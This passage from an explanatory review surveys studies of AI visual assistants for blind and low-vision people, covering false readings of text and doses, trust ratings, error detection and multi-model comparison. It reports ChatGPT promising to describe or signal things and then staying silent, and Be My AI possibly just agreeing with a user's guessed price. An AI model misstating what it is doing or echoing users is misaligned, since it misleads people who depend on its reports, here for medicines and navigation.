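These percentages include questions that VisionPal did not answer, but a user who has just heard an answer needs to know how often answers are false. Of VisionPal's 118 relevant answers to questions about text, 54 (46%) contained false information, compared with 68 of 350 (19%) for all other questions.

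Many of the errors in text were hard to notice. VisionPal gave wrong addresses, cooking times, temperatures and portion sizes. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also report wrong medicine doses, giving the example of 100 mg versus 200 mg. Both are ordinary doses for a tablet, so a listener has no reason to suspect an error from the number alone.

GPT-4o's abstentions did little to prevent such errors. In questions about text, it abstained mostly when it classified the content as sensitive, and it did so inconsistently. It refused to read the details on one participant's envelope but transcribed another's letter in full, including details of his salary. When text was unreadable, it still gave confident answers.

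The researchers suspect that training contributed to the gap between descriptions and answers. Companies train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer a plausible answer to an admission of uncertainty. The study did not test this explanation. The tasks also differ. In a one-sentence description, the model can leave out whatever is hard to make out, but to answer a question about the small print, it has to read it.

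The rates also depend on who took part and what they asked. All 20 participants were experienced users of such apps, and some asked far more questions than others. One man asked 65 of the 626 questions, using VisionPal in his art studio to learn how his clay sculptures looked to sighted people. A group that mostly read food packages would probably have encountered more errors.

### Trust despite the errors

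On average, participants rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5, where 4 meant "trustworthy", and their satisfaction at 4.13. Only 26 of the 446 rated entries received one of the two lowest trust scores. That number cannot be compared directly with the 122 false answers, because a single conversation could contain several, but low trust was still much rarer than one would expect from the errors.

The low scores typically came from people who discovered an error immediately, by acting on the answer or asking someone sighted. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had any blue mould on it. VisionPal said there was none, but a friend nearby saw some, and the participant gave the answer a low trust score. As in the interviews, errors that nobody discovered could not lower the ratings.

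Trust can also lead people to check less. One participant gradually stopped comparing VisionPal's answers with other sources after a run of accurate ones. That is reasonable if the next question resembles the earlier ones, but accurate answers about the colour of shirts are little evidence of how well the app reads a dose.

The researchers had told participants not to make critical decisions based solely on the AI, but participants still used follow-up questions to identify medicines, confirm dosages and check food for allergens. This does not prove that they ignored the advice, since they may have checked the answers elsewhere before acting. However, the error rate for text was highest where such questions require accuracy.

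### Comparison with an older system

The same research group had run a similar diary study with an older kind of AI. For *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) gave 16 blind and low-vision people an app that used Microsoft's image-captioning software. The app produced a short caption but could not read text aloud or answer questions. Over two weeks, the participants contributed 316 usable entries. They rated their satisfaction at 2.76 out of 5 and their trust at 2.43 out of 4.

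Satisfaction was clearly higher with GPT-4o, at 4.13 on the same five-point scale. Trust is harder to compare because the earlier scale had four points with different labels. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues convert their trust score of 3.76 to 3.07 on a four-point scale, which still suggests an improvement.

The two studies' accuracy scores measure different things, although both use a scale from 1 to 3. The average rose from 1.95 to 2.91, but in the earlier study a 3 meant that the caption mostly matched what a sighted person would see, while in the later one it meant that the description contained no hallucination. A vague caption such as "a room" could score badly under the first rule and perfectly under the second. GPT-4o very probably did describe photos better, but the difference between the averages overstates or understates the improvement by an unknown amount.

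The older study also shows how people draw conclusions from what a description leaves out. One woman wanted to enter a chapel only if she could be alone, and she concluded that it was empty because the caption did not mention any people. Her photo does show empty pews, but a caption can omit people who are there, just as Be My AI's first description of the fried eggs omitted the shell.

### How many errors people notice

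The VisionPal diaries show that errors were common and low trust was rare, but not what share of the errors people caught. Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured that share directly in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*. They sent 12 blind and low-vision people a phone and 15 grocery items, including Coca-Cola, Diet Coke and two flavours of sparkling water. At home, each participant went through the set twice, photographing one item at a time, listening to the app's label, and telling the researchers whether they thought it was right and how certain they were.

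The labels were right 76% of the time. On average, participants caught 49% of the wrong ones. They did no better in the second round (46%) than in the first (51%), although they decided faster. Their certainty was a poor guide to whether a label was right, since they were certain or very certain about 90% of the correct labels they accepted and 84% of the wrong ones. Eight of the 12 participants nevertheless disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

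Touch helped when the objects felt different, as with a can of diced tomatoes and a container of chicken broth, but it could not distinguish two cans of the same size. One participant noticed a mistake only because the app had called both cans of sparkling water apricot, and she knew one was mango.

The app was a simple object labeller with a fixed set of names, so the 49% does not apply directly to Be My AI. The task was in some ways easier than daily life, because participants knew which 15 items they had, could handle them, and were looking for errors. The app also replied "Don't know" when its confidence was low, much as Jonathan Mosen wanted Be My AI to do, but it still gave wrong labels in about a quarter of trials. The researchers did make the task harder by choosing several items that are hard to tell apart by touch. Hong and Kacorri expect errors to be harder to find in the longer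 descriptions from tools like Be My AI, but they did not test this.

### Be My AI in daily use

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines how users steer Be My AI's answers, for example by asking for less detail or explaining what they are trying to do. Eleven blind people practised with Be My AI in a laboratory and then used it for ten days in their own lives, sharing 363 interactions with the researchers.

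The researchers recorded whether users felt they had achieved their goal. In 286 interactions (79%), users succeeded after a few turns. Another 53 were short and unsuccessful, and 24 were long exchanges with mixed results, so the overall success rate lies between 79% and 85%.

This figure is not an accuracy rate and should not be compared with VisionPal's 63%. Some interactions failed without a false answer, because the camera missed the relevant part of a package or Be My AI declined to estimate a measurement. Others seemed successful even though the answer was wrong, as when a few participants accepted false readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they could not easily check.

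Participants caught other errors because the answers were implausible. Be My AI gave the expiry date of a bag of salad as February 2024, and the user knew that it "couldn't be that old". It gave the price of a dog bed in a supermarket as $699.90. When the user asked whether the price was actually $69.99, Be My AI gave the right figure. Because his question already contained the answer, Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could not tell whether the model had read the price again or just agreed with him, as it might have done if he had guessed wrong.

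Participants varied in how far they trusted Be My AI to read text. One assumed that it would report only what was printed on a package, the assumption that the VisionPal results most clearly contradict. But for medicines, participants preferred help from a sighted person. Some VisionPal users were less cautious, although the groups are small and a preference stated in an interview is different from a record of use.

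The researchers have published 408 of the laboratory and diary interactions, including the photos and conversations, after removing personal details. Others could use them to count Be My AI's errors, as the VisionPal researchers did for GPT-4o.

### Position and distance

Answers to questions about where something is were also often wrong. VisionPal's users asked only 21 such questions, and about a third of the answers were wholly or partly false. These errors matter more when the user is about to walk somewhere.

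In the live-video study by Chang and colleagues, ChatGPT told one woman that there was a staircase behind her, although her camera was pointing forward and the recording showed no staircase there. The same woman, who has some sight, still found the building's entrance with ChatGPT's help, by heading for a bright area it mentioned and listening for people coming in.

ChatGPT also misled people about what it was doing. One man said he would rotate a spice bottle and asked ChatGPT to tell him when the main label was readable. It agreed, then stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round. Another man suspected that it would describe new things only when asked. It told him it could describe what it saw as he moved, but it said nothing when he panned the camera. "See? It's lying to me," he told the researchers. A third participant asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before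 she found it.

All eight participants tried to get continuous descriptions, and none succeeded. ChatGPT displayed a warning against using it for navigation, but the message vanished quickly and screen readers could not read it.

### Showing users where models disagree

People may miss errors because one fluent description gives them nothing to compare it with, so several descriptions might help. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* reports a test of this idea with 15 blind and low-vision people. The researchers had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each describe the same image three times. Participants received one description, a list of all nine, or a combined version that showed where the models agreed and disagreed. For one photo of a room, for example, the combined version showed that Claude described the main piece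 of furniture as a bed, while Gemini described an armchair or couch.

Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that were false, speculative or merely opinions. They found an average of 0.53 such claims per image with one description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the combined version. Their rating of the descriptions' reliability fell from 5.78 out of 7 with one description to 3.93 with the combined version.

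They also raised more false alarms with the combined version than with a single description (13 versus 5). But their correct reports of false or speculative claims rose from 18 to 91, so a smaller share of their reports was wrong.

Part of this gain comes from the test's design. Nine descriptions contain more false claims than one, so participants had more to find. The researchers also chose difficult images and told people to look for problems, which users rarely do with an ordinary photo. Lower trust was appropriate for these images, but the test does not show whether people would also doubt good descriptions of easy images.

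Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred seeing the differences to getting a single description. But if all three models misread a label in the same way, the summary would list the error under "agreements".
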